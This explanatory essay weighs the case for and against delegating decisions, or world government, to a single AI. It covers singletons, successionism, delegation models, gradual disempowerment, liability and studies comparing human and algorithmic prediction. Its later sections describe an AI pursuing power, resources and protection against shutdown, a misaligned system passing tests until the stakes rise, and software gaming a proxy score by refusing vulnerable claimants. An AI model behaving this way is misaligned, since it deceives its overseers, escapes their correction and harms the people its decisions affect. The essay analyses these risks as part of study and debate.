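# Should a Single AI Govern the World? The Case For and Against Handing Decisions to Machines

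## What handing decisions to AI, and to a single AI, would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already choose routes for drivers, rank job applicants and block suspicious card payments. As these systems become more capable, people have to choose which further decisions to give them and how much say to keep over the results. These choices arise for households, hospitals, government departments and, in the most ambitious proposals, the whole world.

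The discussion involves two claims. The first is that AI systems will come to gather information and decide better than people, so people should hand decisions to them, or will do so whether or not they should. The second is that a single superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, would be a good way to govern the world for the long run if it coordinated everything. The first claim doesn't establish the second, though it is easy to slide between them because a system good enough to run a hospital sounds like one that could run a health ministry, and then larger institutions. A person may want AIs to diagnose illness and settle insurance claims but dread having one AI in charge of everything. Wanting a single world authority doesn't require wanting an AI in that role either, since someone who thinks the world badly needs one may prefer an elected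 parliament.

During a quarrel among AI executives in November 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called turning government over to AI a terrible idea. He had mixed views on AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a whole program, which he treated as a separate question (NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* carries the full post). Castro (2026) remarked in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds these two questions increasingly hard to separate. Amodei distinguishes between kinds of work, but leaves open whether people can take a decision back once an AI has it, and how many AIs there are.

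### How much authority the AI has

An AI has the least authority when it only gives advice. A driver can ignore the faster road a navigation app suggests, and a finance minister still writes the budget when the ministry uses a model to forecast tax receipts.

One step up, the AI makes a decision, but a person must approve it before it takes effect. For example, a shopping assistant picks a flight and its owner confirms the booking, or software drafts the ruling on a disability claim and an official signs it.

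At the next level up, the AI decides with human veto, meaning its decision takes effect unless a person stops it. For example, a car steers itself while someone sits ready to take the wheel, or a tax authority's system pays refunds on its own while an inspector can halt any payment.

In the most complete form of delegation, people hand decisions to an AI and cannot take them back. A parent might put the family savings into a trust that an AI manages permanently, on terms no relative can change. A state might give an AI command of its armed forces in a way that no president, parliament or general could ever reverse.

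Approval and veto look alike on an organisation chart, but they differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose an official has five hundred claims to get through in a day and time to read fifty. If the software needs her approval, four hundred and fifty claimants wait. If she has only a veto, four hundred and fifty decisions go out that no human has read. (Or she signs them unread, and then the approval exists only on paper.)

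When an AI system gives advice, people still make the decision. People delegate when they let another person or system decide but keep the power to take the decision back, as they do when they retain approval or a veto. Handover means giving AI systems governing authority that people cannot, or in practice will not, take back.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argues that successful delegation depends on people being able to understand what a system will do, instruct it, and control it. Control here means the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when understanding and instruction have failed. The plainest form of control is shutting a machine down. Owners can do that to almost any machine today, but Critch and Krueger point out that the internet has no owner and that nobody could easily switch it off by legitimate means.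 A city might likewise keep the legal right to turn off the AI that runs its power grid but be unable to use that right in practice, because the last engineer who could run the grid by hand retired long ago.

So authority can move up the scale without anybody voting for it. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) favours such a transfer in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, and compares it to the way each generation takes over from the last, with no moment at which the old decide to give up power. He adds that some separate decisions would still be necessary, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. If he is right, people would have chances to refuse, though the power-grid case suggests they may not have many.

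### How many systems hold it

A second scale runs from many AI systems, with different owners and aims, to one. Critch and Krueger count the people who delegate as well as the systems. One person (or one institution that acts as a unit) may delegate to one system or to several, and many people may share a single system or use many.

The number of people an AI system acts for matters because of alignment, the degree to which the system pursues what those people want or would endorse. Alignment with one user is a fairly clear idea, though hard to achieve. It is far from obvious what full alignment would mean for a system that acts for eight billion people who disagree about religion, property and how to raise children.

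It can also be unclear how many systems there are. If a thousand ministries each run a copy of the same model, they could be counted as a thousand systems or as one, and Critch and Krueger allow that both views can be useful. For questions of government, a sensible test is whether any copy could catch and correct another's mistake. Copies that share every blind spot cannot do this, so a thousand of them give little more protection than one.

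The two scales are independent, and an arrangement can sit at any point on both:

| | Many AI systems | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advises** | Each government consults a different company's model | All governments consult the same model |
| **Human approval** | Rival systems draft trade terms, and each government signs or refuses | One system drafts a world climate treaty, and governments vote on it |
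| **Human veto** | Each city's system sets road tolls unless the council objects | One system routes all the world's aircraft unless a board of states stops it |
| **Irrevocable** | Millions of AIs hold votes and property that people cannot revoke | One AI governs the world and nobody can remove it |

Only the bottom right-hand cell matches the claim that a single AI should govern permanently. The cell to its left, a handover with no single ruler, also has support. Bentham's Bulldog thinks one of the more promising routes is to give economic and political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they would end up making nearly all decisions.

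Critch and Krueger expect that one powerful AI system would soon become many. Its makers could profit by selling copies, and rival research groups would try to build their own after seeing what it could do. Outsiders would also press for a share in controlling the original, and its makers might disagree about how to use it. If these pressures are strong enough, no single AI would govern unless someone suppressed the competition. Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "singleton", observed fifteen years earlier that a sufficiently large lead might make that possible.

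### Turing, Bostrom and the idea of a singleton

In a 1951 radio talk, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing argued that once machines could think, they would probably soon surpass human abilities, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, citing Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In another broadcast that year, he said that humanity would feel greatly humbled even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

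Scholars still disagree about how much Turing was joking. Taken at face value, the remark is a forecast, not a recommendation. He also spoke of machines, in the plural, talking to each other, so the remark doesn't support the idea that one machine should rule.

The term for that idea, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short paper printed in 2006, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency would have at least the power to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and the power to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The United Nations has neither power. Even a world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

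A singleton could be a friendly superintelligence, a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship, since the definition doesn't require a machine. Bostrom even allows for one without a government. Suppose a moral code includes a rule that followers should favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can detect and punish cheating, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, it counts as a singleton. A singleton also doesn't need to be a single mind. Bostrom (1998) made this point in a mailing-list post while he was still looking for a good definition, and the later paper compares the variety possible within a singleton to that of a liberal democracy.

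All singletons can solve global coordination problems, which is why the good ones appeal to Bostrom. In a coordination problem, each party acts sensibly for itself, but the result is worse for all of them than one they could have agreed on. The standard example is an arms race, in which two states each spend heavily to avoid falling behind, and both end up poorer and no safer.

A single coordinating AI is one kind of singleton, in which the highest decision-maker is one AI system. The opposite is a plural order, where several AI systems and human institutions hold power and check one another. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a world whose members have all come to accept the same values, so millions of separate AIs with identical values could also form one.

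Bostrom also thought that a singleton might last for ever if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenge before it grew. This would be lock-in, where a set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to change. Lock-in and handover can occur separately. A human dictator with good enough surveillance could lock in a regime in which no AI holds any authority. Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, would hand power only to AIs that keep revising their values in the light of new arguments. Those values would stay open to change, though people might be unable to change the rulers.

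### Handover and successionism

Some people hold a view called successionism, that AIs should replace humans as rulers even at the cost of human interests. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes humans as an intermediate step toward silicon successors and treats human disappearance as almost a calling.

Supporters of handover usually want something quite different. Scott Alexander, a widely read essayist on AI, complained in October 2026 that critics were confusing the two. He defends the view that human interests come first and that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests well. Teslo, who argues against him, makes the same distinction, but she objects that she cannot see what democracy would mean in such a world, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it.

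A successionist and a supporter of handover might vote for the same AI but judge the results differently. If people ended up miserable under a flourishing machine civilisation, the supporter of handover would consider that a failure, and the successionist would not. Alexander uses "handover" more loosely than its strict sense allows. One of his five proposals is an AI president who has to win elections, which would be delegation for as long as voters could actually remove it.

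The distinction is not always clear. Bentham's Bulldog does not want people harmed, and he suggests that humans might keep the nearby region of space while AIs put distant resources to the best moral use. Yet part of his case rests on the interests of digital minds, which he thinks could outnumber humans by billions to one. With stakes that large, he finds it hard to believe that disenfranchising humans could settle the matter. Someone who puts human interests first, as Alexander does, need not accept that reasoning.

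### The whole argument in five steps

Joined end to end, the two claims make a single argument:

1. Machines will know more than people.
2. Machines will therefore decide better than people.
3. Decisions should go to whoever decides better.
4. The world's largest problems need one coordinator.
5. So one AI should govern the world.

The claim that machines will know more looks like the safest of these, and it may well be for anything already written down. But governing also takes knowledge that nobody has written down, such as what a farmer knows about one field or how much a commuter would pay to save ten minutes. Economists have argued for about a century over whether any central planner could collect such knowledge, and their debate is the best guide to whether an AI could.

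Evidence can partly answer whether machines will decide better than people. Researchers can give both the same cases and compare the results, and they can study what happened after governments and companies automated decisions. This evidence is strongest where a right answer exists, as with a diagnosis or a forecast. It helps much less with questions such as how to divide a budget between schools and pensions, where people disagree about what a better decision would be. Alignment also matters, because a system can be excellent at achieving its goal and still have the wrong goal.

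The idea that decisions should go to whoever decides better is a value claim that observation alone cannot settle. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that supporters of this idea like to cite self-driving cars: once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people ought to drive far less, if at all. The example supports delegation well, but the passenger still chooses the destination, can go back to another form of transport and has several makers to choose from. A permanent world government would offer no such choices. Amodei replies, in the post that NDTV Profit carries, that champions of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions for millennia, and that a society should not trade away legitimacy or self-determination even if the promise is true. Formal models can show when delegating to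 a better-informed party is beneficial. Political theory and surveys bear on whether people have reason to accept rule by such a party, and whether they want it.

The theory of coordination problems, and the history of how states have managed them without a common ruler, can help us judge whether the world needs a single coordinator. Critch and Krueger mention one success, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage.

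Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The coordinator could be a human institution with AI advisers, since a democratic republic can also be a singleton. And if decisions should go to whoever decides better, that is a reason to keep the power to reassign them, in case the AI gets worse or a better decision-maker appears. A permanent transfer would need the further premise that the AI will stay both better at deciding and aligned, or that the human power to take decisions back would do more harm than good.

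Bentham's Bulldog partly fills these gaps. He argues that AIs could surpass people in virtue, intellect and speed. He thinks they could be more virtuous because developers build them with moral aims, whereas evolution was indifferent to morality. This shows at most that a virtuous AI is possible, so he sets conditions. Before any general transfer of power, he wants strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives, hold stable preferences that change only for good reasons, are skilled at moral philosophy, and have made good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. He also wants a period in which people still make the high-stakes decisions, mostly in consultation with AI. He doesn't need the premise about one coordinator, because he is content for power to pass to a great many AIs.

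The point about speed poses the biggest problem for the middle of the authority scale, where people approve or veto the AI's decisions. If a future threat unfolds faster than any person can react, approval would come too late and no one could use a veto in time. People would then have to choose in advance between forgoing the AI's help and trusting it without a check, before they had seen how it behaves in such an emergency.

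## When it pays to delegate to a better decision-maker, and why delegation spreads

People often hand decisions to experts whose aims differ from their own. An investor uses an adviser whose fees she would rather not pay, and a patient relies on a doctor who gives his case less time than he would like. Both may be right to, because the expert's skill can help them more than the difference in aims hurts them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) starts from cases like these and works out how closely an AI's aims must match a person's before that person should let it decide.

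### Accuracy, values and reach

In the model, a person (the principal) decides whether to delegate to an AI (the agent). Both assign probabilities to the ways the world could be and choose the option with the best average result by their own standards. The principal is unsure what the agent believes and wants, so she assigns probabilities to that as well. Her choice depends on the agent's accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its alignment, and its reach (the range of problems and actions open to it).

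Suppose first that the principal and the agent differ only in accuracy. The principal thinks a currency is equally likely to rise or fall tomorrow. She can bet either way, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong, so each bet is worth 0 to her on average. The agent will give a rise an 80% chance if one is coming, and a fall a 90% chance if one is coming. Either way it picks the winning bet, so letting it choose is worth 1.

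Delegating every possible decision is much more demanding. Using a result that Dorst and others proved in 2021, Herrmann and colleagues show that even when the two share the same goals, she should do this only if she totally trusts the agent's beliefs. In symbols, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_principal[ X | E_agent(X) ≥ t ] ≥ t

where E stands for an expected value. If she learns that the agent expects a project to earn at least a million, she must then expect at least a million herself, and the same must be true of everything else it could estimate. Suppose she thinks it is too optimistic about property. There will be some property deals that she would do better to judge herself, so she can't sensibly hand over everything.

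If their goals may differ too, the condition is stricter still. After she learns what the agent believes and wants, the agent must share every preference she has between actions. Otherwise, she might one day face a choice between two actions they rank differently, and she would lose by delegating it. An AI that only books flights faces a narrow set of choices, so most differences in values never come up, but one that governs a country would encounter nearly all of them. A good record in narrow jobs is therefore weak evidence for giving an AI general authority.

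A narrow job can tolerate a good deal of disagreement. Imagine that the principal will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She puts the chance of rain at 50%. The agent is a timid forecaster that, she believes, puts the chance at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when dry weather is certain. She should let it decide, whatever the price turns out to be. Below 40 cents or above 60 cents it does what she would have done anyway, and in between it buys only when rain is coming. At a price of 90 cents the two would still disagree, since a forecast of 60% would tell her to buy while the agent refused. (She would do better still to hear the forecast and place the bet herself. Advice sometimes beats delegation.)

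For jobs that involve more than one bet but not every decision, Herrmann and colleagues treat each problem as a gamble to accept or refuse. They add up the losses from a decision-maker's mistakes, which include refusing good gambles as well as accepting bad ones, and subtract the value of the good gambles it accepts. The principal should delegate if the agent's total on the problems it would face is no higher than her total on the problems she would face.

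One of their examples shows how easily misalignment can use up an advantage in knowledge. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. The average is 2, so left to herself she always opens it. Bob knows more, because he can look in another box first and rule out one of the three values. But half the time he gets 4 points more than Alice does from opening a box, and half the time he gets 3 points fewer. If Bob shared her goals, his information would raise her average to 2.33. With his actual tastes she gets 1.92, slightly less than she would get alone. When he is eager he opens every box, just as she would have done, and when he is reluctant he leaves some good boxes shut. (The score printed in the paper shows a wider gap than its own table of cases supports, but the verdict against delegating is correct.)

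An agent's wider reach, meaning its access to more options, can outweigh such losses. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and goals, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to the same three plus two good ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, her average payoff is 0.67 and his is 1.9, so she would gain by delegating to him for any fee below 1.23. She would gain even by delegating to an agent who was trying to minimise her payoff, if his worst option were better than her best. But wider reach can also do harm. An AI may be able to manipulate people in ways that no human could, or enter automated negotiations with very high stakes, and an AI that governed the world would have the widest reach of all.

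The model describes ideal reasoners, but real AI systems may have preferences that are inconsistent or change with context. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person could learn whether to delegate by doing it repeatedly and comparing the results. In their early simulations, a standard learning method settled on the better choice, but they warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

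### Who should have the final say

In that model the human's judgement stays equally good whatever the AI does. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) drops this assumption. In its model, an owner can give the final say over a project to an employee or to an AI. One project is best for the owner, another is best for the employee, and a third is bad enough that doing nothing beats picking blindly. The employee learns which is which with probability e, which she can raise only by working harder. The AI learns this with probability E without extra effort, and then recommends the project that is best for the owner. If both know, whoever has the final say chooses. If only one knows, the other follows that one's recommendation.

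Let B be what the owner gets from the best project, and α the fraction of B that the employee's favourite would bring. The owner's average payoff is then

- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the employee has the final say
- EB + (1 − E)eαB if the AI has it.

The employee works less when the AI has authority, because her findings matter only when the AI fails. Athey and colleagues call this "falling asleep at the wheel." If E is at least as large as α, the AI should have the final say no matter how hard the employee would otherwise have worked. If E is smaller than α, the owner has to weigh the AI's reliability against the loss of the employee's effort.

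An example using these equations shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the owner's favourite project brings the owner 100 and the employee's favourite brings the owner 90, while the employee gets half as much from the owner's favourite as from her own. Effort gets steadily harder for her, so that effort e reduces her payoff by half of e squared, where her own favourite is worth 1. If the AI finds the answer 60% of the time, she finds it 70% of the time when she has the final say and 40% when the AI does. The owner averages 81 if the employee decides and about 74 if the AI does. If the AI finds the answer 95% of the time, the owner averages about 92 with the employee in charge and 95 with the AI. With no AI at all, the employee would work hard enough to find the answer every time, and the owner would get 90, which is more than the owner gets under either arrangement with the 60% AI.

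An owner may even want an AI that is less reliable than technology allows, to keep the employee alert. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards projects the employee dislikes so that she works harder to keep it from deciding. Few organisations would deliberately buy such an AI, but the result points to a problem with arrangements in which a person holds only a veto, because the person has less reason to keep watching the AI as it improves.

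### How bad a misaligned AI could be

The worst outcomes in these examples are small. To see what a disaster does to the calculation, suppose a human who makes a decision earns 70 points, an aligned AI earns 90, and a misaligned AI loses L. If p is the chance that the AI is misaligned, delegation pays when

(1 − p) × 90 − p × L > 70

or, after rearranging, when p is less than 20 / (90 + L). The table gives this limit for three sizes of loss, and also for an AI that earns 180 when aligned.

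| Loss if misaligned (L) | Highest acceptable p, AI earns 90 | Highest acceptable p, AI earns 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 58% |
| 100 | 10.5% | 39% |
| 10,000 | about 0.2% | about 1.1% |

If checks cap the loss at 10, delegation makes sense even when the chance that the AI has the wrong aims is nearly 20%. If the loss could reach 10,000, that chance has to be below about 0.2%. Doubling what the AI earns would raise this limit only to 1.1%, while cutting the possible loss to 100 would raise it to 10.5% with no improvement in the AI's skill.

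Being able to take the decision back has a similar effect. Suppose the AI decides once a month for a year, and a misaligned one loses 10 points each month. If nobody can remove it, delegation is still worthwhile only when the chance of misalignment is below 20%. If the owner notices the problem after a month and goes back to the human, a misaligned AI leaves her 80 points worse off once (the 10 it lost and the 70 she would have earned), while an aligned one brings her an extra 20 every month, or 240 over the year. This raises the limit to 75%. The higher limit depends on her noticing in time and on the first month's damage being small. The size and reversibility of the loss therefore matter as much as the AI's skill.

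Supporters of handover can fairly reply that humans cause disasters too. If the human in the example has a 1% chance of losing 10,000, her average falls from 70 to about −31. An AI that could cause the same loss would then be worth using as long as its chance of misalignment was no more than 1.2%. When the stakes are this high, the choice depends much more on whether the people or the AI are more likely to cause the disaster than on their everyday skill.

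Nobody has a reliable way to show that p is as low as 0.2%. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to help him choose. He can't learn much from interviews, references and trial periods, because an applicant who wants the money for himself can do well in all of them. For the same reason, a long run of successful tests is weak evidence that an AI is aligned if a misaligned system could behave well until the stakes were high enough.

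### When a high score misses the goal

A system can be misaligned without being hostile. Athey and colleagues point out that giving an AI the correct objective means defining what the owner wants and putting it into digital form. Often people can encode only a rough substitute, called a proxy.

Suppose a benefits office wants correct decisions but can't check every one, so it scores its software on the share of claims that close within ten days without an appeal. When human clerks decided the claims, this score was a decent guide because careful decisions drew fewer appeals. But software that searches for any way to raise the score may do so by refusing people who seldom appeal, such as claimants who are very ill or who read the language badly. The score then rises while the decisions get worse, and the office doesn't notice because it uses the score to check them.

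Here, more skill makes the outcome worse, because the better the software predicts who will appeal, the more people it can refuse without lowering its score. Skill offsets the difference in values between the investor and her adviser, but we can't assume it always will.

The problem grows when an AI's goal is broader. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that is smarter than humans, considers an AI whose goal is to make money or to reduce pollution. Power, resources and protection against being shut down would help with either goal, so a capable system would have reason to seek them. He compares such a system to corporations that pursue profit and end up lobbying against regulation or undermining research that shows their products are harmful.

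An economy can also do well on a proxy such as output growth while serving people poorly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that about 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Because people do much of the work and buy most of the results, growth has had to serve them to some extent. If AI systems did most of the work and made most of the spending decisions, output could grow fast while more and more of it went into computing centres that serve no human purpose.

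### How delegation spreads

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of such an economy without any AI trying to seize it. Their argument belongs to a family that AI Impacts, a research group, sets out in its simplest form:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give them most decisions where competence matters.
3. AI systems will also get decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they can manipulate situations.
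4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. A future that people don't control will be bad by human standards.

"Better" here can mean cheaper or faster as well as wiser. A company might delegate to a system that makes slightly worse decisions than its staff if the system costs a hundredth as much, so decisions could move to AI even where people have better judgment.

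AI Impacts itself raises the main objection, which is that people already own software far better than they are at particular tasks, and it doesn't seem to have taken power from them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people to decide what the results were for. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, and an AI that can also choose the sum leaves that person with much less to do. Past experience may therefore be a poor guide, but it doesn't follow that the future would be bad. Scott Alexander thinks aligned AIs in control might serve people well, and if he is right, the fifth step fails even though the other four hold.

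AI Impacts explains the shift of decisions to machines partly by manipulation, while Kulveit and colleagues explain it by ordinary incentives alone. A company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must meet minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, but few comparable rules apply to AI. Once people expect machines to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it. Law firms may train fewer juniors, and students may avoid the field, until few people are left who could take the work back, as with the city's power grid.

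Aguirre imagines a chief executive who gets an AI aide because her rivals have aides that make faster and better decisions. It carries out her orders in ways she can't follow. It also advises her on what to order, and the advice is so consistently good that her job eventually consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". A general whose enemy uses AI in its command system faces the same pressure, with less time to think.

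Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made a related argument in an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, published on OpenAI's site as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) with a note that the views are his own. He asks readers to imagine a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and decide where to invest better than human competitors who also use AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong reason to step back. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, the market may come to serve machines as much as people.

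Ball strongly dislikes this prospect and complains that much of the AI industry regards it as inevitable, whether or not they think it good. He may be overstating the agreement, since AI executives quarreled the following month. But people can all expect something to happen and still argue over whether it is desirable.

Competition could produce a result that no owner wants. For example, two delivery firms each charge $100 for a job that costs them $97, including $5 for people to review an AI dispatcher's decisions. One firm dismisses its reviewers and cuts its price to $96, so it earns $4 a job instead of $3. If the other firm matched that price and kept its reviewers, it would lose $1 on every job. It dismisses them too, even if both owners would have preferred to keep theirs.

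### Whether law, liability and customers can hold it back

The firms cut the reviewers because nothing offsets their $5 cost. If the reviewers prevented more than $5 worth of mistakes per job, both firms would keep them without outside pressure. Athey and colleagues' model gives some reason to expect this where the AI often fails and the human is still paying attention. The case is harder when the reviewers prevent harm to other people, or a rare disaster that doesn't appear in the firms' accounts.

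A law can deal with this directly. If every delivery firm has to employ reviewers, no firm can gain an advantage by dismissing them. This is the usual remedy for a coordination problem, so competition within one country can't force anyone to delegate unless the government allows it. At present the law often encourages delegation, because some rules and taxes apply to employees but not to AI. Governments could narrow that gap by imposing similar costs on AI.

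Aguirre doubts that ordinary regulation would be enough. He argues that safety standards wouldn't stop people from letting AI run their companies, and that AI developers already fight hard against outside limits. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that grow rich by replacing people will spend some of the money influencing politicians and public opinion. But Aguirre also proposes legal caps on the computing power used for AI, enforced through the few firms that make the chips. His claim that competitors have to delegate assumes a world without such limits.

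The pressure to delegate is harder for rival states to resist, because no higher government can order both their armies to keep people in command. Bans can also lead people to develop a technology in secret. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of the lecture, reports that Ball would rather use agreements and incentives for AI companies than direct regulation, because he fears regulation would drive development underground, as the war on drugs did. The article criticizes this approach because it could give a few companies, presumably including Ball's own, a government-backed monopoly.

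Under liability, courts make someone pay for the harm. If dismissing the reviewers saves the firm $5 per job but adds a 1% chance of a $600 claim, which costs $6 on average, the firm keeps the reviewers. Aguirre wants strict liability for AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, meaning that a developer would pay for harm however careful it had been. More limited systems would get legal protection, which would encourage companies to build those instead.

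US law differs from this. Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that an influential 1998 guide for judges moved product design cases towards weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to asking whether the maker was careless. Under such a test, an AI that makes fewer mistakes than people may be easy to defend even when it causes an accident no person would have caused. Liability could even encourage delegation. If an AI became clearly better than doctors at reading scans, patients might sue a hospital that refused to use it.

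It also matters who is liable. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* would place liability mainly on developers. That gives them a reason to build safer systems, but it may give the firms that use those systems less reason to pay for reviewers. It is worse if the blame falls on whichever person was nearest, which the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *The Machine Answers, The Human Is Blamed* discusses the term in connection with the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat in the front seat. A company that can shift blame onto an employee in this way has a reason to keep someone in that role, but little reason to give them real control.

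Liability is least effective against the largest losses, because a company can't pay more than it has. In the earlier example, a misaligned AI could lose 10,000 points. If the firm using it has only 100 points, it can't lose more than that, so it will delegate as long as the chance of misalignment is below 10.5%. For everyone else, delegation is still worthwhile only if that chance is below about 0.2%. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but insurers can also run out of money, and after an irreversible disaster there may be nobody left to sue.

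Customers could make up the $5 by paying more for deliveries that a person has checked. Some people already buy according to their values or boycott companies, and consumer spending is large enough for this to matter. But customers would have to know which decisions a person had checked, and they never hear about most of the decisions behind a product, such as which supplier to use or where to build a warehouse. Aguirre adds that markets give companies no natural reason to prevent harms such as mass surveillance or the concentration of power, which fall largely on people outside the transaction. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most people get their spending money from work, so if AI replaces their labour, their power as customers shrinks just when they need it. Welfare payments or shares in AI companies could preserve some of that power, though people would then depend on governments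 continuing the payments, or on having bought shares in time.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out too much of this resistance. He reads them as including plenty of feedback that speeds up the loss of control and none that slows it. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise against it and sometimes refuse the technology because they feel it is being forced on them, so that different countries end up on different paths. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off serious social conflict before any such AI exists. The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they treat resistance mainly as something that economic pressure wears down, and they give reasons why it might fail without showing that it must. Competition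 can make delegation very hard to refuse when one firm bears the cost of keeping people involved and others get the benefit, but governments can change who bears that cost.

Ball offers some evidence that the process is slower than many expected. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his remark that if someone had described today's AI five or ten years ago to believers in inevitable displacement, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He conceded that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones, society may have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism. Employment figures are also an imperfect measure of who decides, since the delivery firm's reviewers might all keep their jobs while approving every route the dispatcher suggests.

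## Experiments comparing human and machine decisions

How much a person gains by delegating a decision to a machine depends partly on how much more accurate the machine is. Psychologists began measuring this difference long before conversational AI existed. Psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty studies in which a professional and a simple statistical rule predicted the same outcomes, such as which parolees would reoffend or which students would get good grades. In all but one, the rule did at least as well as the professional.

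Later studies mostly supported his conclusion. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies on health and human behaviour. Mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The rules clearly beat the experts in 63 studies, roughly tied in 65 and clearly lost in 8. The experts' experience made little difference.

Much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. A doctor may judge the same file differently on Monday and Friday, while a formula gives the same answer every time. Meehl also described a case that favours the human. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows he has just broken his leg can do better. Such exceptions exist, but experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to see them too often.

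### Bail decisions and life outcomes

Researchers often can't see what would have happened if someone had decided differently. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which covers about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges decided whom to release before trial, and state law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant wouldn't return to court. An algorithm can learn to predict that risk from past cases, but nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The jailed defendants may also have been riskier than released defendants with identical files, because judges saw how they behaved in the courtroom.

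Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80, and chance largely determines who gets which judge. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are all known. The algorithm can pick the ten riskiest of them to jail, leaving 80 released. It has chosen better than the strict judge if fewer of its 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80.

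The algorithm chose better than the judges. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants it placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. In a simulation, following the algorithm cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut the share in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. The simulated results rely partly on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. They also treat a judge as mistaken if she released a risky defendant because jail would have made him lose his job or leave his children alone.

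A machine can predict better than a person and still predict badly. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 4,242 American families when their child was fifteen, including the child's school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job. The teams had almost 13,000 pieces of information about each family, covering the child's birth to age nine.

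On the scale the organisers used, 0 means doing no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complex machine-learning models barely beat a simple formula with four inputs. The organisers did not test social workers on the same families, so the contest doesn't show whether people or models predict better. But none of the models would have been much use to an official trying to predict which children would need help in six years. Newer methods may find more in the same data, though some of what shapes people's lives, such as a chance meeting or an employer's bankruptcy, isn't in the data.

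### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments collect predictions before anyone knows the outcome, so an AI can't have read the answer in its training data, as it could have in a retrospective study. Organisers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

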